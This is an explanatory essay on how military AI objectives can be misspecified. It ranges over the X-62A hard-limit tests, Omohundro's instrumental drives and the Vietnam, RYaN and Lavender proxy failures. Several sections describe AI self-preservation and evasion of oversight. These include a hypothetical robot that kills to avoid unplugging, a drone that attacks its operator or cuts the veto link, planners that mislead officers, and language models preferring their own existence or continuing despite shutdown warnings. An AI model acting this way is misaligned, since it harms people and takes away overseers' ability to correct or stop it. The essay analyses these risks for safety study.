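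In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes that brought the aircraft within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (DefenseScoop, 2024). Two thousand feet is about 20 times the distance of Heron's closest passes.

In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the Air Force's test pilot school, said that for the team to trust an agent, the agent had to achieve the dogfight's objectives while complying with pilots' established norms for safety and ethics. DARPA said the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024).

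Two pilots were on board the X-62A as a precaution. Officials refused to reveal how often the AI won, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Heron's advantage survived the safety rules. How much the rules reduced combat performance matters a great deal to a commander deciding whether to keep them.

Officials expected this work to help the Air Force build drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' prototype first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October. First flights mainly test the aircraft, so they reveal little about what the software would optimise for in combat.

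### Penalties and hard limits

Designers can make a system follow a rule by penalising violations during training or by adding separate software that blocks them. It is unclear from public accounts of the dogfights how much the X-62A relied on each method.

A system that maximises its total score will break a rule whenever doing so gains more points than the penalty subtracts. In the reward for Lockheed's selector, holding the enemy in its sights earned up to 5 points at each step, while flying too low lost at most 4. A low pass that kept the enemy in its sights could therefore still raise the program's total score. The penalty rose steeply below about 1,400 feet, and at 1,000 feet the simulator ended the fight and counted it as a loss. An early version of Lockheed's program still lost 7 of 300 test fights this way. The version that entered the final lost none that way, but 300 fights without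 a violation are still compatible with a true rate of about one violation per hundred fights.

A hard limit rules out an action however much the system would gain from it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a way to enforce such limits, which they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began an escape manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It then calculates h, the smallest margin that would remain between the aircraft and any of its limits. The command that reaches the aircraft is a mixture:

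command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, where λ = e^(−βh)

A positive number, β, determines how early Guardrails intervenes. When β is 1, the escape manoeuvre gets about 5% of the control at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1, and all of it at zero. Since λ depends only on the margin, no amount of reward for crossing the limit can change this split.

In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while a human pilot tried to climb and then dive out of that range. Guardrails kept the aircraft inside the range, and it passed all 14 tests over five flights. When the limit was on g-force, the aircraft exceeded it by fractions of a g because it took a moment to respond to each command. The mathematical guarantee also relies on a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

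A person flew the aircraft in all these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a related filter supervised a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and made the simulated X-62A turn away from another aircraft.

A hard limit would also fix the missile example. If the software had to send at least one interceptor against every missile heading for a town, each town would have some defence, however low a value the staff had given it. But if missiles were heading for three towns and the battery had only two interceptors, the software could not satisfy the rule, and someone would have to decide what it should do instead. With a penalty, the software would still produce a plan. Guardrails avoids this problem by keeping the aircraft in situations it can still escape from, but an air-defence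 battery can't control how many missiles the enemy fires.

Hard limits also need something to measure, and altitude is easy to measure. Browne and Bailey give the example of a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it looks for a target. It has to respect no-strike zones and ceasefires. A no-strike zone is an area on a map, so software can treat it much like the edge of a test range. Someone has to get a message to the weapon about a ceasefire, possibly through jamming. A rule against attacking civilians is only as reliable as the software that recognises them. Browne and Bailey accept that nobody can fully guarantee alignment. They suggest clearing a system for use when extensive tests find no violations, but those tests would still miss situations that the testers didn't imagine.

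### What makes war harder than civilian work

Hospitals and delivery firms also have to turn their aims into numbers, but war adds several difficulties. One is that large wars are rare, so developers have few real examples and must rely on exercises and simulations, as Wiener expected they would for nuclear war. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Jon Lindsay recalls Parnas's objections in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Military software usually becomes reliable because people fix it in the field, and the Navy even flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to do this. But the shield's software would have had to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

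A military system also faces an opponent who adapts. In the missile example, an enemy who works out that the software scores the airbase at 10 and the town at 1 can fire one missile at the airbase to draw both interceptors, then hit the town with the other missile. Drivers might get around a traffic system's rules for their own convenience, but they seldom try to make it fail. Parnas also pointed out that an enemy could change how its weapons behave on the day of battle. Lindsay expects opponents to feed false data to military AI, move the fighting to places it wasn't trained for, and attack new kinds of targets.

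This gives armed forces a good reason to keep their values secret, but secrecy also hides mistakes. The townspeople are the people most likely to object to a value of 1, and an army is very unlikely to show it to them.

Designers of civilian machines can usually treat any injury as a failure, so they can penalise it heavily and shut the machine down when someone gets hurt. A weapon's objective has to count some deaths as successes, so its designers can't use harm in general as a warning sign. If the software mistakes a civilian for a soldier, the death raises its score when it should have lowered it.

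Aims also change during a war. An army may want to destroy a bridge on Monday to stop an enemy advance, but need it on Friday for its own. Unless someone updates Monday's value, the software will still recommend destroying the bridge on Friday. Lindsay notes that people on the same side also disagree about what they are fighting for: parts of an army differ over strategy, political factions differ over when to negotiate, and others dispute which targets are legitimate. A staff can leave these disagreements unsettled in a written order, but it has to choose a number for V_j.

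### Lindsay's argument about institutions

Lindsay, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that these difficulties have a common cause. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, where judgement means ranking outcomes and deciding what each is worth. For example, a weather program can predict rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable.

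Lindsay argues that data and judgement depend on institutions. Companies have shared technical standards, enforceable contracts and ways to settle disputes, so they can collect consistent data and agree on what they want. War tends to break out where such institutions are weak, so Lindsay concludes that the conditions that favour AI are the opposite of those that favour war.

He tests this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell consider favourable to machine learning:

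- well-defined inputs and outputs
- large sets of digital examples
- clear goals and feedback
- no long chains of reasoning that need common sense or wide background knowledge
- no need for a detailed explanation
- some tolerance for error
- a problem that changes slowly
- no need for physical skill or mobility

Lindsay thinks war makes all of these conditions harder to meet. Tolerance for error comes closest to being met, because commanders accept that some bombs will miss, but even that fails in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. On clear goals, he observes that real war aims are ambiguous and that armies tend to measure their own performance instead, as human staffs did before AI.

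He still sees uses for military AI. Armies are institutions whose doctrine breaks complicated operations into standard steps, and he expects automation to work best where those steps are most routine, as in logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. He thinks AI may also do well in tactical fights that designers can model as a game of destroying more enemy forces and losing fewer friendly ones, although winning such fights doesn't settle the political dispute behind a war.

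Some of this argument is now out of date. Lindsay wrote soon after ChatGPT appeared, when he could describe AI as automated prediction and artificial general intelligence as science fiction. General-purpose models now do long tasks that need reasoning and broad knowledge, so the fourth condition rules out much less than it did. His point about judgement is less dated. A capable model might suggest a sensible value for the town, possibly a better one than the staff's, but the army would still have to decide whether to accept it, and officers who disagree about the war would also disagree about that decision.

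The obvious reply to Lindsay is that missile defence is part of war and yet, by most of the eight conditions, a good task to automate. Radar provides well-defined inputs, and the choice is whether to fire and at what. A rocket's flight follows stable physics, and the operators know within seconds whether an interception worked. Frequent rocket attacks on Israel have also given Iron Dome's designers plenty of real examples.

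Lindsay can accept most of this, since he expects machines to do well at standardised tasks. The kind of missile defence also matters. Parnas objected to a shield that would face unknown decoys in a kind of war nobody had ever fought, with no chance to learn from earlier attacks, whereas Iron Dome's engineers can learn from one attack before the next.

Even in the easy case, a person has already made the judgement that Lindsay considers hardest to automate, by deciding what counts as a building worth defending and how much it is worth. The software calculates from there. That division of work is reasonable when there are few values and people can correct them between attacks. It helps much less with software that plans a campaign, which would have to assign values to thousands of things whose importance changes as the war goes on. Its operators might wait months to learn whether a victory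 had brought the ceasefire closer.

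## Would a machine with a military goal resist being stopped?

If an army gives a town the wrong value in its software's goal, it can limit the damage if someone notices and switches the software off. Wiener feared that people would notice too late. Even if they noticed in time, Omohundro feared, the software might stop them from switching it off, without anyone having programmed it to protect itself, because it can't achieve its goal while it is off.

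### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro set out the argument in his paper on autonomous technology, which a journal published in 2014. It has four steps:

1. Armed forces and companies gain from fast decisions, so they take people out of them.
2. Mistakes are costly, so designers make their systems choose consistently, which means coming close to maximising expected utility.
3. Such a system gains from staying in operation, acquiring resources, copying itself and becoming more efficient, whatever its final goal.
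4. A simple utility function gives no weight to people who get in the way, so most simple utility functions lead to harm unless designers write other concerns into them.

Missile defence illustrates the first two steps. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates the rest with an imagined robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so this one has a reason to resist the safeguard that roboticists often cite to reassure nervous visitors: "We can always unplug it!" Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, but there is a 10% chance that someone unplugs it before the first. Its expected total is 900 wins. If locking the door takes as long as one game and removes the risk, the total rises to 999, so a robot that maximises expected wins locks the door. If a roboticist keeps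 trying to get in, killing him may raise the total further, because the utility function doesn't penalise murder.

The same calculation gives the robot reason to break into other computers for more processing power, to steal money to hire chess tutors, and to copy itself so that the copies could go on winning if someone destroyed the original. The robot also gains from protecting its utility function. If engineers changed the function to reward checkers as well, the robot would play less chess, which counts as a loss under the current function. Military software ordered to hold a province would have the same problem if the government decided to give up part of the province for a ceasefire, because the ceasefire would count as a defeat under the old objective.

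Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. This claim is more modest than the chess story suggests, since designers can supply the contradiction. He also limits it to powerful systems. He explains that a system with very little computing power can at best respond to stimuli, and that with more it can learn, then deliberate, and eventually redesign itself. A simple machine might have no way of working out that it would score higher by staying on.

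Omohundro (2013), in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, claims that "Most simple utility functions will cause harmful behavior". There is no agreed way to count utility functions, so "most" isn't a measurement. But a simple function covers few things, and a system that can affect many others has no reason to spare them. The battery defending the airbase and the town had a very simple utility function, but the harm it could do was limited because it could only launch interceptors.

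Unlike a chess robot, a weapon may be built with destruction as its goal. Omohundro sorts harmful systems into seven categories, and the third worst is "murderous" systems, whose utility functions reward destroying other systems. A weapon that earns points for destroying enemy radars meets this definition even when it works as its owners intend.

Eshelman and Derrick (2015) summarised Omohundro's drives for American officers in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, published in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. One of their examples is a system that becomes more efficient by shutting down a power grid that people need but it doesn't. They asked the Pentagon to set up a working group on goal-driven AI, and noted that the military's Cyber Command was preparing for human attackers but not explicitly for artificial ones.

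### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that attacked its operator. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) describes what he said. In his account, the drone's job was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final "go/no go". Training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked the operator when his vetoes stopped it from doing so. After its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried his vetoes.

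None of this happened, even in a simulation. The Air Force denied running any such test, and Hamilton said he "misspoke". According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, which Full Fact could not trace. Hamilton still said that nobody needed to run the test to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

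To see why he thought so, suppose there are ten sites, the drone earns one point for each one it destroys, and the operator vetoes four of the strikes.

| What the drone does | Points for sites | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Attacks the operator, before there is a penalty | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Attacks the operator, with a penalty of 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Cuts the radio link | 10 | 0 | 10 |

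The penalty protects the operator only because he vetoed no more than four strikes. If he had vetoed six, obeying would score 4 and attacking him would still score 5. An operator who vetoes more strikes because he is careful about civilians is therefore in more danger than a careless one. A penalty above 10 would always protect him, but it would not stop the machine from cutting the radio link. The designers could add a penalty for that too, but they would then have to think of every other way a veto might fail to arrive.

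The story also assumes that silence counts as permission. If the weapon can't fire without a "go", a drone that cuts the link scores nothing for any site the operator hasn't already approved. Requiring a "go" would be a hard limit, like the ones that kept the X-62A inside its altitude range, and it would work however many points the sites were worth.

Another fix is to count only authorised strikes. Obeying still scores 6, while attacking the operator or the link before he has approved anything scores zero or less. The drone now gains from keeping him alive and in contact. But it would score 10 if he approved every strike, so it also gains from influencing him. For example, it might describe a missile site without mentioning the clinic next door. It could learn to do this without planning to deceive anyone, because training will reinforce reports that leave out clinics if they get more approvals.

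Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that this problem affects even benevolent goals. Planning software might have to maximise the total welfare of a province's million inhabitants, while five officers have the power to overrule it. Killing the inhabitants would lower its score, but misleading the officers would lower it by at most the welfare of five people, or 0.0005% of the total if everyone starts out equally well off. Misleading them therefore raises the software's expected score whenever it predicts that its own plan will beat theirs by more than that. Clark's argument applies only to a system that treats its goal as settled and gives no value to being corrected, and he acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common such systems are.

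Software that only recommends targets could have the same incentive. If a developer rewarded it whenever officers accepted its recommendations, a persuasive but inaccurate report would earn as much reward as an accurate one.

Hamilton was only partly right that nobody needed to run the test. The arithmetic shows which strategy scores best, but not whether a drone would find it. A system that learns by trial and error can discover only what its simulator lets it try. For the drone to discover this strategy, the simulator would have to include the operator and the tower as things it could hit, stop the vetoes once they were destroyed, and keep awarding points. A simulator for teaching a drone to find missile sites would probably include none of this. Software that already contains information about how radios and chains of command work, and can use it to plan, would find the strategy more easily.

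### Jamming, capture and impersonation

Armed forces have good reasons to build some of the protections Omohundro feared machines would develop by themselves. He predicted that systems would harden themselves against damage, keep their data in several places, guard against intrusion and learn to detect deception. An army fighting a competent enemy would want all of these, and some of them make a system harder for its owners to stop.

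Designers have to decide, for example, what a drone should do when it loses contact. If it flies home, the enemy can defeat it with a radio jammer. If it continues with its last orders, jamming won't stop it, but a commander who learns that the target is a school can't call it back. This second rule also rewards the drone for cutting the link itself, as in Hamilton's story, because its own side can then no longer veto its attacks. If losing contact sent the drone home, cutting the link would end its mission and stop it from earning points.

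Guarding against fake commands causes a similar problem. An enemy who could fake a stop command might ground a whole fleet, so each drone has to check that its commands are genuine. Suppose a check strict enough to catch nearly every fake also rejects 5% of the genuine commands that arrive over a noisy link. An army that orders 200 drones to stop would then fail to stop about ten of them. Sending the command again helps if the failures are random, but not if the enemy is still jamming those ten.

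An army also doesn't want a captured drone to work for its captors, so designers may make its objective hard to change in the field. But that protection would also stop an owner who has lost the codes from changing it. Omohundro's theory gives armies another reason to lock the objective, because he expected a defeated system to accept changes that preserved part of its original goals if it would otherwise be destroyed.

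This conflict doesn't depend on machines being intelligent, and parts of it are old, since nobody can call back an artillery shell once it has been fired. It matters more the longer a system can act and the more it can reach. A drone that steers itself only through the last stretch of its flight will hit or miss before anyone has time to change their mind. A swarm that can wait above a city for hours, or software that defends a network for months, is much more dangerous to leave out of contact with its operators.

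Designers can limit the danger by making permission expire. If a drone may attack only within ten minutes of its last approval, jamming can't extend that time, though the drone also can't do jobs that take longer. Omohundro suggested that early autonomous systems shut themselves down whenever conditions go outside tight limits. This would work better in a laboratory than in a war, where the enemy can deliberately push conditions outside the limits to trigger a shutdown.

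### A formal model

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics. Its model divides the universe into separate regions. A machine assigns a utility to the final state of each region and takes the actions that lead to the highest total. Some actions need resources, and some produce more resources than they use.

Let H be a region whose state doesn't affect the machine's utility, and let u be the highest utility the machine can reach without resources from H. Suppose it can extract resources from H and recover whatever it spends doing so, and that with those resources it could carry out a plan worth more than u. Every optimal plan then takes resources from H. If the state of H does affect the machine's utility, but by at most Δ, every optimal plan still takes resources from H as long as they make possible a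 plan worth more than u + Δ outside H.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. In a very small version, regions A and H have three bits each. The machine scores a point for every 1 in A and nothing for H. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and releases one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1.

Region A starts as 000. If the machine leaves H alone, it has to burn one bit of A to change another, so it ends with 1 point. If it burns all three bits of H, it ends with 3. If H starts as 111 and each 1 there is worth a quarter of a point, leaving H alone gives 1.75 points, and burning all of H still gives 3. The machine reliably leaves H alone only if a 1 in H is worth more than a 1 in A.

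Region H could stand for a neighbourhood that a campaign planner's utility function ignores. If the neighbourhood's electricity, buildings or roads would help the campaign, the best plan uses them, whatever this does to the residents.

The theorems are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit, but they are useful because they make the assumptions visible. The machine in the model knows what every action will do and always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that the model may therefore tell us little about which plans a real, limited system would find. They also expect a machine to trade with people instead of robbing them when it gains more by trading, which suggests that a machine much weaker than the army around it would have to cooperate.

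The model is least informative about shutdown because its machine stands outside the universe it acts on. Shutdown can be represented only as a region entering a state after which the machine's actions have no effect, a solution Benson-Tilsen and Soares call crude. Their results support Omohundro's claims about resources much better than his claims about self-protection.

### Loosemore's objection

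In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argues that a machine of this kind would be incoherent. To be unstoppable it would have to be very intelligent, so it would know that its reasoning, data and programming can all contain errors. Yet when its programmers told it that its plan resulted from such an error, it would ignore them. Loosemore calls the assumption behind this behaviour the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and claims that Omohundro's drives depend on it. He expects such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself. He favours systems that reach decisions by balancing a very large number of weak constraints, and points out that seven billion people already work this way.

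This objection doesn't work against Hamilton's drone. The drone could know that nobody meant it to attack the tower, and attacking the tower would still score 10, because its utility function counts missile sites and not its designers' intentions. By that measure the attack isn't a mistake, so there is no contradiction for the drone to notice.

Loosemore's argument is stronger when a system is unsure about something its objective does count. Suppose a drone gains 1 for destroying a missile site and loses 9 for hitting a hospital. It calculates a 5% chance that a building is a hospital rather than a missile site, so a strike has an expected utility of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. If a veto raises that chance to 50%, the expected utility falls to −4. Cutting the radio link would lower this drone's expected utility, because it would miss warnings that help it avoid hospitals. Clark accepts that a system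 truly uncertain of its objective may do better by deferring to a veto than by avoiding it.

In war, impersonation weakens this protection, because an enemy who sends enough fake vetoes could teach the drone to ignore real ones. Suppose the drone estimates that nine out of ten vetoes come from the enemy, and that a fake veto reveals nothing about the building. After a veto, the chance that the building is a hospital is then 9.5%, and the strike still has an expected utility of 0.05. The drone therefore attacks, although the value it places on hospitals has not changed.

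### Would help and will pursue

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a more careful objection than Loosemore's. He separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that intelligent systems will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A chess robot that values only chess would lack those reasons to hold back. Thorstad thinks that people who worry about AI seizing power have mostly assumed that real systems will be as single-minded as that robot.

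Some researchers have tried to answer this question by counting possible goals. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, keeping options open is the best strategy for most reward functions, and shutting down removes a machine's options. As a simplified example, suppose a machine can either shut down or go on to one of three other final states, and each of the four states has a different reward. Shutting down has the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible rankings.

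Thorstad replies that the result depends on how the states are divided. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states in which the machine does something like counting sheep. With nine of these and the same three alternatives, Dreamland contains the best state in three quarters of the orderings, so by the same style of argument, most machines would choose to be harmless. He adds that training doesn't produce goals at random, just as it isn't mere luck that someone helps an old lady across the street instead of robbing her.

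The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also doubts the counting arguments. According to Clark, Gallow argues that if a machine's desires were random, we should not think it more likely than not that the machine would choose to promote its own survival. Clark answers that stopping a machine early makes it less likely to achieve a goal that takes time, and that this is true without counting any other goals.

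Clark's answer is especially strong for a weapon, because an army chooses the weapon's goal. If a drone scores one point per missile site, there is no need to ask what most possible goals would favour. Thorstad's bank robbery example still matters, because whether the drone attacks the tower depends on what else its designers put into the objective and how much weight they gave it.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) applies a similar objection to a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's conditions, a system that expects better results from staying on will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One condition is that, apart from the results, the system is indifferent to whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would prefer to eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when asked. A system might likewise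 generally prefer to continue but prefer to stop when asked, either because it values the request itself or because the request is a sign of danger.

This is a good answer for systems that give some weight to people's requests. A score for destroying missile sites includes no such weight, so designers would have to add it. They would also have to make sure that a request to stop reached the system despite enemy jamming, and that the system accepted it as real even though the enemy might send fake ones.

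### Do language models have utility functions?

General-purpose models seem more likely than other systems to understand what an off switch is. But nobody writes a utility function for these models, and in 2025 researchers disagreed about whether large language models behave as if they had one.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which outcome they would prefer from each of many pairs. They looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest gave circular answers, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, less than 1% of the time. Some models ranked their own existence above human well-being, a preference that would matter if someone tried to switch them off.

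A month later, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) questioned whether such measurements capture anything stable. The paper is about tests of cultural values. It cites earlier work in which small changes in a question's wording shifted the answers by more than the differences between the preferences being studied. Mazeika and colleagues had swapped the order of the two options and combined the results. This accounts for one source of instability, but averaging can also hide how much the answers vary.

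Even a stable ranking might have no effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven newer models had consistent preferences. The fitted utilities predicted about 94% of the choices the researchers had set aside for checking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose winning entry would earn funding for some outcome. If preferences worked as incentives, the models should have written better when the prize was an outcome they ranked highly.

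Entries written for a high-ranked outcome beat entries for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no different from chance. The models were able to write better, since entries won 76.8% of the time when the instructions stressed the importance of doing well. Consequences did matter when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated consequence.

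These results weaken the case for inferring directly from a model's consistent answers that it maximises expected utility, but they are less reassuring about military planning. The models in the experiment could affect the outcome only by writing better, and the effort they put into an essay may reveal little about how they choose between outcomes. Planning software makes such choices directly, which is closer to what Mazeika and colleagues asked models to do. Neither study gave a model a long operation to run and then tried to stop it, and both used models weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

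### Which systems in use could do this?

Omohundro's argument applies to a system only if being stopped would make its objective harder to achieve, and the system can work this out and act to prevent it. That action must also not be ruled out by a hard limit or by something else in the objective. Most military AI fails at least one of these conditions.

| System | Could it work out that someone might stop it? | What could it do about it? |
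|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence software | No, it predicts the paths of rockets | Nothing, it only assigns interceptors |
| Drone that steers itself to a target | No, it tracks the target and its own position | Very little, it only steers |
| Software that ranks people as targets | Probably not | Change its rankings |
| General-purpose model that gives advice | Yes | Try to influence its users |
| General-purpose model that operates other software | Yes | Whatever its access allows |

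The first three may have badly written objectives, and enemy jamming may make the drones impossible to recall, but neither problem comes from an instrumental goal. If an officer can't stop Iron Dome in time, it will be because incoming rockets fly too fast for the officer to react.

General-purpose models know enough about people and computers to meet the condition about working it out. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, several kept working after a warning that continuing would shut them down. His bank robbery comparison also applies best to these models, because their training covers a great deal of human morality as well as the task. The models capable of protecting themselves lack the single-minded objectives of the most narrowly focused weapons, which are too limited to do so.

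A developer could remove this protection by taking a general-purpose model, training it further on a simple military score, and giving it control of the software that carries its operators' commands. The Pentagon's Agent Network, which is supposed to cover everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, is the announced project most likely to combine all three. Hegseth's memorandum doesn't specify how developers should train the agents, or whether an agent could access the channel that carries an order to stop.

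## Have armed forces been misled by the measures they maximised?

An army can pursue a badly specified goal without any software. Its officers may understand what their government wants, but they also know which numbers get them promoted. They can then end up pursuing a number that is easy to report instead of the result it was supposed to measure.

When armed forces seem to have been misled by a measure, the cause may be a bad objective, bad data or a bad policy. Asking what would have prevented the harm helps to distinguish them. If a pilot bombs a school because a map labels it a barracks, a correct map would have saved the children, so the data were at fault. If a commander bombs empty barracks because his superiors judge him by the number of buildings he destroys, a correct map won't stop him, so the objective is at fault. If he knows that a school stands next to the barracks and his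 orders let him bomb the barracks anyway, his superiors have decided to accept deaths at the school, so the cause is their policy.

### The body count in Vietnam

The United States fought in Vietnam to keep a non-communist government in power in the South. The war had no front line, so commanders couldn't show their progress on a map. General William Westmoreland, who led US forces there from 1964 to 1968, hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the communists lost soldiers faster than they could replace them. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had risen at the Ford Motor Company by managing with statistics, and he wanted numbers on the war too. The *body count*, the reported number of enemy dead, seemed to show how close the crossover point was.

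The body count was a poor proxy even when soldiers counted honestly. Analysts in McNamara's own department found that the communists started most of the fights, so they could hold back whenever their losses grew too high. Killing a guerrilla also didn't make his village more loyal to the government in Saigon, and might well make it less loyal if the same shells killed his neighbours.

Officers had strong reasons to report high body counts. A battalion commander often had only about six months to earn a good evaluation, and his superiors compared his count with those of other battalions. Each headquarters that passed the figures upward also benefited from high counts and had little means of checking them. Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, later surveyed Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam and published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). Of these generals, 61% said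 that the count was often inflated, and only 2% considered it a valid measure of progress.

A unit could inflate its body count by inventing deaths, which misled Washington without killing anyone. It could also kill civilians and report them as enemy soldiers. Philip Caputo, a former Marine lieutenant, recalled a rule of thumb that any dead Vietnamese was a member of the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas of the South.

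The best-known case is Operation Speedy Express, which Major General Julian Ewell's 9th Infantry Division carried out in the crowded northern Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. Ewell pressed his commanders hard for kills. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins* reports nearly 11,000 enemy casualties and almost 750 captured weapons, or roughly one weapon for every 15 casualties, and about 270 American dead.

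The Army explained the gap by saying that its troops had killed many of the enemy at night or from the air, when they couldn't collect weapons, and that some guerrillas carried none. But Wikipedia's *Operation Speedy Express* cites an internal Defense Department report that put civilian casualties at 5,000 to 7,000. If the division counted all of them as enemy, they made up 46% to 64% of its total of 10,889. The remaining dead would still outnumber the captured weapons by at least five to one, so the Army's explanations may be partly right, or some of the reported deaths may never have happened.

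The Army was slow to look into it. Ewell received a larger command before the operation was over. In 1970 a soldier from the division wrote anonymously to Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff, that the pressure for a high body count was getting civilians killed. In 1972 *Newsweek* published an investigation by Kevin Buckley and Alexander Shimkin, who had noticed how few weapons the division had captured. The internal estimate of civilian deaths stayed secret for decades.

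### The Soviet model of a surprise attack

In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services went on alert and began a new collection programme, RYaN (from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack), to look for signs of a surprise American nuclear attack (CIA, 1997). The aim was sensible, because Soviet leaders needed to know in time if an attack was coming.

The programme included a computer model, which The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates to 1979. PFIAB, a board that advised the US president on intelligence, reviewed the episode in 1990. It found that a special unit of the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran the model to "objectively measure the correlation of forces", meaning the overall balance of power. The model was supposed to warn Soviet leaders if their country became so weak that they might need to attack first.

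According to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the Soviet computer model used more than 40,000 weighted elements. It set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power on the same scale. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score was 45.

That number measured strength, but the leaders wanted to know what the Americans intended. A stagnant Soviet economy would lower the score even if American plans had not changed. The KGB also had no way to check its weights against experience, since no country had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on another nuclear power. Wiener had expected the same difficulty with the rules of a nuclear war game, where the damage figures would have to be guesses.

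KGB officers abroad received lists from Moscow of things to watch for. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said these included lights burning late in government buildings and the price paid to blood donors, although British donors aren't paid. He also said that officers had to report alarming signs even when they didn't believe them, so those who reported the most signs looked the most diligent.

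Suppose, with invented figures, that Moscow listed 300 signs of an attack and each had a 2% chance of looking alarming in an ordinary week. Officers would find about six alarming signs every week. If they reported those six and left out the other 294, Moscow would keep receiving apparent evidence of an attack that nobody was planning. These reports would reinforce its fears and lead it to ask for more.

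In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. American intelligence played down the scare at the time, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) later concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* blames groupthink among Western agencies, which thought the Soviets felt superior. PFIAB judged that the Soviets believed the balance had turned against them.

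People still disagree about how close this came to war. The CIA's study also describes the fear as largely genuine. But the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during Able Archer, and that RYaN was still far from fully working. PFIAB described the Soviets as "highly dependent" on the computer model during the scare, but the available figures don't show the score falling below 40, so nobody knows whether the Soviets would have acted on such a score. Most of what outsiders know comes from Gordievsky and PFIAB's review, which the US government kept secret until 2015.

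### Target lists in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel said its war aims were to destroy Hamas's ability to fight and govern, and to free the hostages. Its officers had new software for finding targets. According to The Conversation, a system called Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) identifies buildings and facilities that militants may be using, while another called Lavender marks people as potential targets.

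Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), had already praised such software for how quickly it found targets. He said the army used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the machine found 100 a day. That is roughly 700 times the rate people had achieved. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra targets brought Israel any closer to its aims.

The main source on Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously. They said the army depended almost completely on Lavender during the first weeks of the war, and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

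The officers described constant pressure to supply more targets. Lavender gave each person a score, and the army chose the minimum score for treating someone as a target. One officer said that on days when targets ran short, they attacked people with lower scores.

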